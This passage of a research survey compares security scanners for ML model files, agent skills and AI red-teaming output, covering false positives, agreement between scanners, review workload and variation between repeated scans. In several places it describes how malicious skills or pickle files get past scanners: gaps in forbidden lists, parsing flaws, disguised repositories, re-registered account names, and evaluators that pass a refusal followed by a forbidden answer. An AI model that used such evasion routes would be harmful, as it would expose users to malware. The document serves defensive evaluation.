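| Fickling's rating | Unmodified | With the team's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Likely safe | 142 | 620 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 2,370 |
| Likely unsafe | 2,834 | 4 |
| Crashed | 24 | 24 |

The unmodified version has a false positive rate of 94%, or 95% excluding the 24 crashes that the team counted as correct verdicts. (The figures in the patched column add up to 3,018, so at least one of them must be wrong.) Qin and colleagues got a similar result on other files, where Fickling flagged 99.6% of the benign models it could scan. They explain that Fickling's default list permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, while most models also need functions from machine-learning libraries.

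The patch added the functions that PyTorch's weights-only loader permits. Most files then moved only from "likely unsafe" to "suspicious", because they still failed Fickling's separate check of how data flows through the file. Pradhan and colleagues still count these as false positives, so the total fell by only 16%, to 2,374.

Whether the milder label, "suspicious", saves any work depends on how reviewers use it. Reviewers who open every file with a warning are spared 460 of 2,834 reviews. If they ignore files rated "suspicious", only four are left to check, but that is safe only if malicious files usually get a worse rating. The team reports how many malicious files the patched version flagged but not which rating they received, so its results don't support ignoring the label.

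### How the choice of benign files changes the result

picklescan and ModelScan flagged none of the 3,000 models. That was almost guaranteed, because Hugging Face uses picklescan itself and a commercial relative of ModelScan, and Pradhan and colleagues had already removed the files that the hub's scanners flagged. The zeros therefore don't show that either scanner has a low false positive rate. Fickling isn't among the hub's scanners, so the selection had no such direct effect on its result. If anything, removing files with unusual functions should have helped it.

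The weights-only loader shows how much the choice of files matters:

| Sample | Refused by the loader's default list |
|---|---|
| 3,000 popular text-generation models that the hub hadn't flagged | 54 (1.8%) |
| 1,426 popular repositories with models only in pickle format | 219 (15.4%) |
| PickleBall's 252 benign models | 95 (37.7%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the middle row counts repositories with at least one such model, and Kellas and colleagues calculated it by comparing each model's functions with the list. But the spread is far too large for these differences to explain all of it.

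In the PickleBall test, the loader refused every model from four libraries and accepted every model from the other twelve. Its false positive rate of 37.7% is therefore the share of benign models that came from those four libraries. The rate would have been much higher if the sample had included twice as many YOLO models, which the loader refused.

### Malicious files that scanners missed

Security advisories for picklescan show how the scanner can miss dangerous files. GitLab's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) describes a dangerous function that was missing from the forbidden list, and OSV's *GHSA-hgrh-qx5j-jfwx* (2025) rates the problem's severity 8.8 out of 10. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hf6h-9wq7-hmjg* (2025), picklescan also matched the names of forbidden modules exactly, so related modules with longer names got through. GitLab's *GHSA-fj43-3qmq-673f* (2025) concerns functions in NumPy,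 a numerical library. Forbidding the whole library would flag the many harmless models that depend on it.

Scanners can also miss malicious files because of how they read them, not just because of gaps in their lists. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) reports a flaw in how picklescan read pickle files that also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. If a file exploited this flaw, clean results from all of them would have been no more reassuring than a clean result from one.

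Advisories don't show how often scanners miss real uploads. Ali and Case offer some evidence on this. They used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models that people uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer, and it had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of files:

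| Scanner | Malicious models caught (of 41) |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) |
| picklescan | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) |

ModelScan and picklescan did far worse here than on the PickleBall files, where they caught 89% and 94%. The comparison includes only the 41 models that ModelShield found, so it can't show what ModelShield missed, and it favours scanners that detect the same attacks.

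Malicious models are also much rarer on the hub than in the PickleBall set, where they make up a quarter of the files. In that set, picklescan flagged 6.3% of the benign models. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 6,700 of the 105,000 uploads, along with the 23 malicious ones it caught, and more than 99% of its flags would be false. The real false-positive rate on the hub may well be lower, because Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that define their own kinds of model, and such models tend to need unusual functions.

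### Several scanners on one hub

Hugging Face shows results from several scanners beside each file. According to its *Hub documentation*, it redesigned the page to make room for other scanners when it added Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner. It has since added JFrog's scanner and, as VirusTotal (2025) announced, VirusTotal's results.

The hub gives each file the most severe label from any of its scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), so a single false positive is enough to mark a harmless file. If five scanners each wrongly flagged 2% of files, and their errors were independent, the hub would wrongly flag 9.6%. The same study found that more than one of the hub's scanners flagged harmless models containing Lambda layers, a feature of the Keras library that lets a model include custom code. At least one scanner also missed a Lambda layer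 that opened a command shell.

Qin and colleagues looked at the hub's pickle scan in particular. They collected its results for 8,859 files from recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month:

- 5,840 files were "safe".
- 2,998 files were "caution".
- 21 files were "unsafe".

The researchers inspected all 21 files marked "unsafe" by hand and judged every one benign. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`. Malicious models seldom become as popular as these, so the label may be right more often on obscure uploads. Nobody checked the 2,998 files marked "caution", about a third of the total.

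Checking even one such warning can take a lot of work. Hugging Face's scanner warned about suspicious imports in a flair language model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to go through its operations and then read the flair library's source code to confirm that the operations were needed.

Qin and colleagues also ran picklescan themselves, on the 21 "unsafe" files and 685 benign ones for which the hub had no result. It flagged about 25% of the files it could scan. Without the 21, which were in the sample because the hub had flagged them, the rate was 22.8%, still well above the 6.3% on PickleBall's files. picklescan also reports imports that it doesn't recognise, and Qin and colleagues probably counted those warnings while Ali and Case didn't.

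No published study appears to have measured how often the hub's scanners agree on a large sample of files. The PickleBall results allow an estimate for the public versions of picklescan and ModelScan. Each wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 benign files. If those were the same 16 files, the two scanners agreed on every benign file. They differed on between 4 and 12 malicious files, so on the same assumption they agreed on at least 96% of the collection.

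JFrog, which sells a scanner, says that Hugging Face's earlier scanners produce many false positives. Its *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that some models the hub marks as dangerous are harmless and that some malicious ones go unmarked. The 21 "unsafe" files and the picklescan advisories are consistent with these claims, but they don't show that JFrog's scanner makes fewer of these errors. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's scanner as "built with the goal to reduce false positives", which describes its purpose rather than its measured accuracy.

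### Checking how a model uses a function

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to avoid the problem with lists. It follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and records how the file uses each function that isn't on a permitted list. A language model then judges whether that use is normal for rebuilding a model. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered.

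Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 92 malicious and 959 benign files, including the PickleBall collection with its mislabelled file corrected. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the benign ones, for an F1 of 0.966. The best existing scanner in the test scored 0.776. The team assembled the test set themselves and included two attacks of their own that DITTO is designed to address, so the result needs an independent check.

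## How far scanners agree on public agent skills

Two studies from 2026 compared several scanners on tens of thousands of public agent skills. Neither had human labels for the skills.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from GitHub and three marketplaces. Two of the marketplaces are ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, and Skills.sh, which lists skills stored on GitHub. Both publish results from the scanners they use. The team added Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analyzer of its own, which asks GPT-5.3 whether a skill shows signs of risky behaviour. The scanners flagged these shares of the skills they examined:

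| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | – |
| GPT-5.3 analyzer | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

The highest and lowest rates come from different marketplaces, so differences between the skills may explain part of the gap. For example, 44.1% of ClawHub skills contain a script, compared with 16% or fewer elsewhere. But on Skills.sh alone, the highest rate is seven times the lowest.

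All five Skills.sh scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them:

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

The GPT-5.3 analyzer flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged. It flagged 27% of Skills.sh skills overall, so if the 27,111 skills are typical, it was only slightly more likely to flag a skill that Cisco's scanner had flagged.

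The other study, by Koc and colleagues, covers the 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. It compares VirusTotal, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and the registry's static analysis, which searches code and text for dangerous patterns.

| Flagged by | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 | 39.3% |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 | 2.7% |
| Static analysis only | 805 | 1.2% |
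| SkillSpector and static analysis | 3,043 | 4.5% |
| SkillSpector and VirusTotal | 2,818 | 4.2% |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 118 | 0.2% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. The second figure mostly reflects SkillSpector, which flagged almost half the registry and accounts for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. Of the skills that static analysis flagged, just 18% had no flag from another scanner.

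### Measuring agreement

Jaccard overlap is the number of skills that both scanners flagged, divided by the number that at least one of them flagged. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and static analysis flagged 4,434, with 586 in common:

Jaccard overlap = 586 / (5,225 + 4,434 − 586) = 0.065

If the two scanners flagged skills independently, they would both flag about 343 skills by chance (5,225 × 4,434 / 67,453). The actual overlap is 1.7 times that.

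Cohen's kappa corrects for chance and also counts the skills that neither scanner flagged:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result for 87.42% of skills. Chance alone would produce 86.70% agreement, because each scanner leaves more than 90% of skills unflagged. Kappa is therefore (0.8742 − 0.8670) / (1 − 0.8670) = 0.054, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

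The highest Jaccard overlap that Koc and colleagues found was 0.104, between static analysis and SkillSpector. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, seven times as many as static analysis, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.135 even if SkillSpector had flagged everything that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of those skills, compared with the 49% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.082, and the same imbalance limited it to at most 0.138. Both measures therefore make the agreement look weaker than it is.

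Neither Jaccard overlap nor kappa shows whether the flags are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 skills are malicious. If one scanner flags ten of them and a second flags the other ten, their Jaccard overlap is zero, even though every flag is correct and together they find all 20. If both scanners instead flag the same 20 harmless skills, Jaccard and kappa are both 1, but precision and recall are zero.

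VirusTotal and static analysis gave different results for 8,487 skills. This disagreement proves an error only if both scanners check for the same problem. If one checks for malware and the other for dangerous code, both could be right in every case.

### Different risks or false positives

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners look for different risks: VirusTotal for known malware, and SkillSpector for excessive authority or behaviour that doesn't match a skill's stated purpose. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. OpenClaw also says in its announcement of the data that it doesn't consider the low overlap a problem with any of the scanners.

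Holzbauer and colleagues instead conclude that scanners produce many false positives because they examine each skill apart from the project it belongs to. They recommend their own method, which adds that context.

The registry's verdicts offer a partial test of the two explanations. ClawHub gives each skill an overall verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills with each verdict:

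| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but few of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the reverse. This suggests that the scanners respond to different things, because a less accurate version of VirusTotal should still flag malicious skills more often than suspicious ones.

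However, different risks don't easily explain why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills less often than clean ones. Malicious skills also run code and handle credentials, and in labelled tests SkillSpector caught at least 69% of them when it used a language model. Koc and colleagues suggest the evidence was in bundled code or publisher information, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine.

Missing results could be another reason. SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, and the study counts these as not flagged. If the registry blocked known malware before SkillSpector could scan it, many of the 192 malicious skills without a SkillSpector flag could be among those 1,247. The study doesn't break down the missing results by verdict.

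The verdicts also depend on the scanners, because a language model, usually GPT-5.5, reads all three scanners' results before it decides. OpenClaw treats SkillSpector's flags as advice that can't block a skill by themselves, and one skill with 173 SkillSpector findings was still only rated "suspicious". The registry had also worked with VirusTotal to find skills containing known malware and ban their publishers automatically. If the model follows the same priorities, it would tend to call skills flagged by SkillSpector suspicious and skills flagged by VirusTotal malicious. That could produce some of the reversal even if both scanners looked for the same risks.

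The malicious group is also mixed. It includes pkiv/browse, a browser-automation skill that promotes ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry can reasonably ban such a tool even though it may not harm the person who installs it. None of the three scanners flagged another 50 of the 206 malicious skills.

Grouping each scanner's flags by verdict gives more support to the false-positive explanation:

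| Scanner | Flags on malicious skills | Flags on suspicious skills | Flags on clean skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 150 (3%) | 3,228 (62%) | 1,847 (35%) |
| Static analysis | 26 (1%) | 3,053 (69%) | 1,355 (31%) |
| SkillSpector | 14 (under 0.1%) | 19,209 (58%) | 13,633 (41%) |

By the registry's verdicts, at least 97% of each scanner's flags are on skills that aren't malicious. Users who treat a flag as a reason to review a skill first, rather than as a sign of malware, will agree with the registry about 60% to 70% of the time. That agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the model had already seen the flags.

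A flag on a clean skill can also be accurate. The skill scald/granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login from an existing desktop session. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while the registry rated it clean. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the flag describes the access the user is accepting.

#### Why scanners flag harmless skills

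Someone has to read the flagged skills to decide between the two explanations. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,790 findings that five scanners, including SkillSpector, raised on skills labelled benign.

The largest group, 36% of the findings, concerned access to credentials or local data. Nearly half of these involved normal use of a service. For example, the skill clawcall makes phone calls for the user. A scanner flagged it because it sends an access key to ClawCall, the company that issued the key.

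Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit. In 54% of those cases the code used only local inputs, in 45% the scanner had misread harmless code or text, and in only 1% the input was something an attacker could control. Most of these findings were therefore mistakes even for a scanner meant to find vulnerabilities rather than malice.

The results differed for findings that a skill's behaviour didn't match its description or permissions, more than half of which came from SkillSpector. In 43% of these cases, the mismatch was real, such as permissions broader than the skill needed. The skills in these cases weren't malicious, as Koc and colleagues would expect. In another 39%, the alleged mismatch was incorrect or poorly supported.

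The low overlap is therefore partly due to scanners looking for different risks and partly due to their mistakes about the risks they are meant to detect. These findings all come from skills labelled benign, so they can't show what share of all flags on ClawHub are mistakes.

Even when scanners disagree because they inspect different risks, a missed finding can still harm users. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that told users to download and run a program. No antivirus engine flagged the skill, because the package contained almost no code. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to read the instructions, detected the attack, and several antivirus engines flagged the downloaded program. The engines may have been right about the package, but a user who relied on that result and followed the instructions would have installed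 malware.

### Why VirusTotal's rate changed

In the first study, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills for which it had results (4,421 of 12,213). In the second, it flagged 7.75% of all skills, or 8.0% of those with results (5,225 of 65,640). The number of skills with results had grown more than fivefold, but the number flagged had risen by only 18%.

The registry may have become safer as it grew. In early February 2026, when VirusTotal had analysed only about 3,000 skills, it linked 314 malicious ones to a single publisher. Removing such skills and adding thousands of harmless ones would lower the rate of malicious skills.

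However, the registry's own assessments changed much less. OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.93% of skills in the first study, and 38.1% had a suspicious or malicious verdict in the second. OpenClaw changed its process between the studies, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if safer skills were the main reason for VirusTotal's drop, the registry's rate would probably have fallen further.

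A change in what counts as a VirusTotal flag seems more likely. When the partnership began in February, OpenClaw based a skill's status on Code Insight's verdict. It automatically approved skills rated benign, added a warning to those rated suspicious, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. OpenClaw expected some false positives at first. According to VirusTotal, Code Insight also flagged many skills for poor security practices, such as excessive permissions or passwords written into the code. This would explain why VirusTotal's rate in the first study was so close to the GPT-5.3 analyzer's.

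Koc and colleagues instead describe VirusTotal as a collection of antivirus engines and services that check the reputation of web addresses. If the registry had stopped using Code Insight to set the status, or had made it less sensitive, the rate would have fallen sharply.

Nobody has confirmed such a change. ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026), a results page dated 30 April, shows a suspicious verdict for a skill called ClawGuard and part of Code Insight's explanation. That part cites the skill's powerful access to the system but doesn't identify any malware. Code Insight was therefore still in use a month before the second study's snapshot.

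The uncertainty also affects the argument about different risks. If the VirusTotal flags in the second study include Code Insight's verdicts, some of those flags come from a language model reading a skill's instructions, which SkillSpector also does. The study would then not cleanly compare malware detection with analysis of instructions.

### Checking skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues tested their explanation by examining the GitHub repositories that contain flagged skills. A command that looks suspicious in isolation may make sense as part of a larger project.

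The researchers started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository in which Cisco's scanner had rated the skill high or critical and the GPT-5.3 analyzer had scored it above 3. They drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs and were able to copy the repositories for 2,887 of them.

A language model then compared each skill with its repository. It read up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README file, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project's subject and code, and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

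The check cost about $0.0097 per case, or $0.0021 when the model provider could reuse parts of earlier prompts. Checking the whole sample cost about $24, including retries. At the higher price, checking all 8,153 cases would cost about $79.

#### What the rule can miss

The 15 suspicious cases all meet three conditions: the skill fits the code in its repository, the repository itself looks suspicious, and the repository isn't a security tool. These conditions therefore exclude a malicious skill if its repository looks harmless or if the skill has nothing to do with the rest of the project, though such a mismatch might itself be a warning sign.

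An attacker could use this by adding a malicious skill to a copy of a genuine project. The README and most of the code would look normal, and the malicious part could be in a file the model doesn't read. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a harmless-looking repository.

Their own study also found that the marketplaces listed 121 skills from seven abandoned repositories whose account names an attacker could have registered again. The attacker could then have rebuilt the old project with a malicious skill in it. The team reserved the account names to prevent this.

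The team also calculated a context score from 0 to 100, based on how well the skill fits the project and on the repository's age, activity and popularity. In 121 cases the score was below 40, meaning the repository gave little support for the skill. These cases are mostly separate from the 15, whose average score works out at about 48. Counting both groups as suspicious would raise the share from 0.5% to as much as 4.7%, so the result depends heavily on whether a low score counts as suspicious.

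#### How strong the validation is

Two researchers tried to review 20 randomly chosen repositories from the flagged set. Two of the repositories were no longer available, and both researchers judged the other 18 benign.

This supports the view that most of the flags were false positives, but the sample is small. If 15% of the repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain only benign ones about 5% of the time. So, at 95% confidence, up to about 15% could be malicious, which would be more than 400 of the 2,887 cases. The two missing repositories may also matter, since malicious ones are more likely to disappear.

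The reviewers relied on each repository's documentation, code structure and functionality, which is similar to the evidence the language model used. A well-disguised attack could have deceived both. The sample was also unlikely to include any of the 15 suspicious cases, so it doesn't show whether those are malicious.

The result doesn't extend to ClawHub, because the team left its skills out. ClawHub hosts them itself, so there were no GitHub repositories to compare them with. Yet the team was concerned about false positives partly because ClawHub had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. The check is still useful for deciding which flagged skills to examine first, and Holzbauer and colleagues describe the context score as a triage tool rather than a final verdict.

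### Counting repositories instead of skills

The way researchers count flags can also make a marketplace look more dangerous. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a Skills.sh skill as malicious if at least one scanner flagged it, and a repository as malicious if it contained at least one such skill:

| | Skills flagged | Repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12,004 of 62,219 (19.3%) | 3,878 of 8,451 (45.9%) |
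| More than 1,000 GitHub stars | 1,656 of 7,725 (21.4%) | 268 of 528 (50.8%) |
| More than 1,000 installs | 122 of 755 (16.2%) | 105 of 171 (61.4%) |

Less than a fifth of the skills had a flag, but almost half the repositories count as malicious. If each skill had an independent 19.3% chance of a flag, a repository with three skills would have a 47% chance of at least one, and a repository with seven, which is about the average, would have a 78% chance. The actual share of repositories counted as malicious is lower than 78%, probably because many repositories contain only a few skills and flags tend to cluster in the same repositories.

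Counting repositories instead of skills even reverses one comparison. Skills with more than 1,000 installs were flagged less often than skills overall, but the repositories associated with them were flagged more often than other repositories.

Combining scanners inflates the 19.3% figure. Skills.sh uses three, and no single one flagged more than 13.76% of skills.

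## Reports from practice on review work and repeated scans

Someone has to check each flag to find out whether it needs a fix, so a scanner with low precision creates a lot of review work. If a scanner's results differ from one scan to the next, reviewers have to redo some of that work.

### What a reviewer does with a flag

A reviewer usually first tries to reproduce the problem. For a jailbreak, this means sending the same prompt several times, because an attack that works on 5% of attempts will probably fail on the first retry. The reviewer also reads the response or the flagged code, in case the scanner misclassified it, and considers what an attacker could do with the weakness in the deployed system.

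One weakness can produce several flags, so the reviewer merges duplicates. Noumi and colleagues found this hard to automate in Inspectra, a security-testing product they built and operate. Inspectra can detect the same flaw in the source code and again in the running application, and its agents may give the two findings different names. Merging can also go too far. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model scanner for ordinary code whose database merges findings by location. The database kept only one record for five reports about WordPress because they pointed to the same line, and the team had to correct the count.

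The reviewer then fixes the weakness or dismisses the flag, usually giving a reason. Salesforce's *False Positives* tells developers who submit software to the company's AgentExchange marketplace to explain in writing why each false positive is harmless. Palo Alto Networks' *Override Attack Success Status* describes an audit trail that records every verdict a user corrects.

Reviewers who read only the flagged results can't catch missed findings. NVISO also checked the tests that had passed, and so found the attack that promptfoo had missed.

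### How many hours review takes

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how long people spend reviewing flags from scanners of AI systems. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), but the interviews were about how practitioners build and evaluate collections of attacks.

The closest figures come from ordinary software. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, interviewed five developers and reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They estimated that checking one warning from the company's code analyser takes about 10 minutes. A second person rechecks every dismissed warning, so a false positive takes about 20 minutes in total.

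Suppose an AI scanner raises 300 flags and each takes 10 minutes to check. The 10 minutes is an assumption, since Tencent's estimate is for a different kind of tool.

| Precision | Correct flags | One check per flag | With a second check of dismissals | Total time per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 50 hours | 70 hours | 23 minutes |
| 20% | 60 | 50 hours | 90 hours | 1.5 hours |
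| 5% | 15 | 50 hours | 97.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

Review times vary widely. A reviewer can recognise a plain refusal in seconds, while clearing the flair model on Hugging Face required reading a library's source code. At 10 minutes per skill, checking each of the 35,600 ClawHub skills with at least one flag once would take one person about 5,900 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

Improving a scanner's rules can save far more time than speeding up review. mcpvuln's developer ran successive versions of the small scanner for tool servers on about 280,000 lines of officially maintained MCP code. The first version reported 3,642 findings and the second reported 23. At 10 minutes per finding, review time would fall from 607 hours to less than four. These are the developer's own figures, and fewer flags on clean code don't show whether a scanner still finds real flaws. The developer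 also reports that the scanner detected all 16 flaws in a demonstration collection, but this is a small test.

Automatic testing can reduce the work, but it also produces backlogs. The scanner by Wu and colleagues raised 2,933 findings in 14 projects, and then tried to trigger the suspected flaws:

- 644 produced a crash or other evidence when the program ran.
- 1,099 were not bugs or not exploitable, in the system's judgment.
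- 382 looked reachable in the code but produced no evidence.
- 808 were still untested.

The 14 projects included a group of MCP servers. The system tested all 36 findings there and got evidence for 12.

False alarms burdened developers long before AI scanners existed. Du and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the code analysers CodeQL and Infer were wrong more than 95% of the time when they searched large projects for one common type of bug. Language models have since made it easy for anyone to submit a plausible report. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, a maintainer who spends 10 minutes on each report needs more than three hours of review to find one real bug.

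### Refusals counted as jailbreaks

While working on Inspectra, Noumi and colleagues received a scan report that listed many successful jailbreaks. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase from the request. The evaluator had counted the phrase as a sign of success. They give no numbers, and this is a developer's account of its own product, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

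Language-model evaluators can also produce false positives. *Refusal Scorer*, a page in Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, warns that some of the tool's evaluators give high scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" because they mention a bomb. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, adds that off-topic replies also caused false positives, while disclaimers and polite wording could hide harmful content. The PyRIT team had noticed these errors in its own work but didn't know how common they were. Collecting several hundred human-graded responses to measure them took months.

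*Our Security Tests Were Lying to Us* (Jared's AI Journey, 2026), a personal blog post, gives a more detailed example, though it is weak evidence. It describes a test of 43 versions of a set of prompts, 38 of which failed. The evaluator gave one risk point for a refusal word, three for "could", four for "first" or "here is", and three for a response longer than 800 characters, so a detailed refusal could get the maximum score of 10. Failed connections also scored 10, and in one run 685 of 810 calls failed because the tester exceeded the provider's rate limit.

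After the blogger changed the scoring, all 23 current prompts passed. The blogger concludes that all 38 failures were false, but the post's final results still list 20 older versions as failing. The new rule can also miss real failures, because it looks for a refusal in the first 300 characters and, if it finds one, ignores the rest of the response. A model that refuses and then supplies the forbidden answer would pass, which is how PyRIT missed a jailbreak in the 2024 Fujitsu study.

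### Using a language model to check flags

Language models can check flags cheaply. The repository check for agent skills, for example, cost about one cent per case. But the models may dismiss real weaknesses.

Du and colleagues tested several methods on 433 Tencent warnings, of which 328 were false. One method, which combined Claude Opus 4 with an analysis of the possible paths through the code, removed 94% of the false positives and kept 88% of the real bugs, for $0.12 per warning. By Tencent's time estimates, this would reduce human review from about 127 hours to 22, but reviewers would miss 13 of the 105 real bugs. With a basic prompt and no path analysis, the same model removed only 26% of the false positives and lost more of the real bugs.

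Asking a model to reconsider its own answer can make the answer worse. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested this on security alerts, which warn of possible attacks on a running system. One self-review method increased false positives from 8 to 65. With another, the model passed on only 67 real incidents to an analyst, down from 121.

More reviewers don't necessarily help either. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents, some told to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. GitLab's *Detect false positives automatically* says security professionals should review the AI's assessments.

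### Repeated scans of the same code

Two Inspectra customers independently told Noumi and colleagues that repeating a scan produced a different number of findings, even though the code and model version hadn't changed. Noumi and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which affects each decision the model makes. If a scan involves 100 decisions and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way again, two scans will make all the same decisions about 37% of the time. With 500 decisions, the chance is below 1%. Two scans can still reach the same findings through different decisions, and Noumi and colleagues don't say how much the customers' counts differed.

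Wu and colleagues measured the variation by running their scanner ten times on the same version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Pillow is ordinary code, so the numbers may not apply to scans of AI systems. In every run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places in the code:

| Result | Locations |
|---|---|
| Flagged in a single run | 125 to 147 |
| Flagged in at least one of the ten runs | 243 |
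| Flagged in all ten runs | 56 |
| Flagged in only one run | 55 |

Repeated scans produced a fairly stable number of findings, but not always the same ones. Nearly all the differences arose because the model classified the same piece of code as a bug in one run and as harmless in another. It often changed its classification of several pieces of code at once if it had assessed them in the same batch.

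A second run of the scan added 32 new findings on average, and a third added 18. Each run cost about $161 in model fees, and each new finding also needs review. At 10 minutes per finding, checking the findings from an average run would take about 22 hours, and checking all 243 would take 40.

Repeated scans produced more findings but still missed most of the real vulnerabilities. Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities in the scanned version. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. Sixteen never reached the model because the scanner's earlier stages hadn't selected the affected code or had filtered it out, so further repeat runs would not have found them.

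To reduce false positives, a user could keep only the findings that appear in every run. In this test, that would have cut the list from 243 findings to 56. It would also have discarded at least three of the four known vulnerabilities, because a typical run reported only one of them.

A stable finding can still be false. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the 56 stable findings were real. Cisco's text rules for tool servers always give the same verdict on the same description, yet their flags identified malicious sessions no better than chance. Maiorano ran ten identical scans on targets with fixed responses and expects the counts to vary with real models.

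*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found a closer link between whether a finding recurs across scans and whether it is correct. Snyk used language models to scan JavaScript code five times and compared the results with those of its own code analyser. Of the models' findings that the analyser also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. The models also reported 161 findings that the analyser didn't. Half of these appeared in only one run, and 14% in all five.

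Snyk treats the matching findings as true positives, but its analyser isn't independent ground truth. Some of the other 161 findings may be real flaws that it missed. The test mainly shows that models are consistent at finding what a conventional analyser finds. The Pillow vulnerabilities may have been harder to recognise. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that none of the models tested gave consistent results over three identical scans, and recommends running each scan several times.

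Scan results can also change because a model provider changes its safety filters. The part of Inspectra that writes attacks began refusing tasks it had done the week before. A user could mistake the resulting drop in successful attacks for an improvement in the target. Noumi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of checks before each series of scans to detect such changes.

### Severity thresholds and suppression lists

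A severity threshold saves time by hiding less serious findings, so its reliability depends on how the software assigns severity. DefectDojo, a program that collects results from security tools, rates a successful PyRIT attack as high severity. If PyRIT can't determine whether an attack worked, DefectDojo rates it as low, even though, according to its documentation, a person needs to read the conversation. A team that views only high-severity findings would miss these cases. DefectDojo doesn't import attacks that PyRIT records as failures, so a successful attack wrongly recorded as a failure would be missing even from the full list.

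*Prompting the Priorities* (2025), by contrast, found that every language model it tested rated the severity of vulnerabilities too high more often than too low. A threshold based on such ratings hides fewer flags and saves less review work.

Some scanners let users filter findings by confidence instead, but a confidence score isn't necessarily a measured probability. trustmcp, another small scanner for tool servers, bases its scores on how specific each rule is, so a finding with a score of 0.9 may not have a 90% chance of being correct.

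A suppression list stops a scanner from reporting findings that someone has already dismissed. GitLab's *SAST false positive detection* describes a feature that requires users to give a reason for each dismissal, then keeps the finding out of future scans unless someone reintroduces it. Reviewers don't have to check the same false positive after every scan, but if the first reviewer dismissed a real vulnerability by mistake, later scans won't bring it back to anyone's attention.

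The scope of a suppression also affects whether the scanner reports later flaws. In trustmcp, a developer can add a comment that hides every finding on a line of code or only those from a named rule. Suppose someone uses the broader comment to dismiss a warning about a harmless shell command, and a later edit lets users supply part of that command. The scanner would hide the new flaw. The narrower comment would hide it as well if the same rule flags both the original command and the new flaw.

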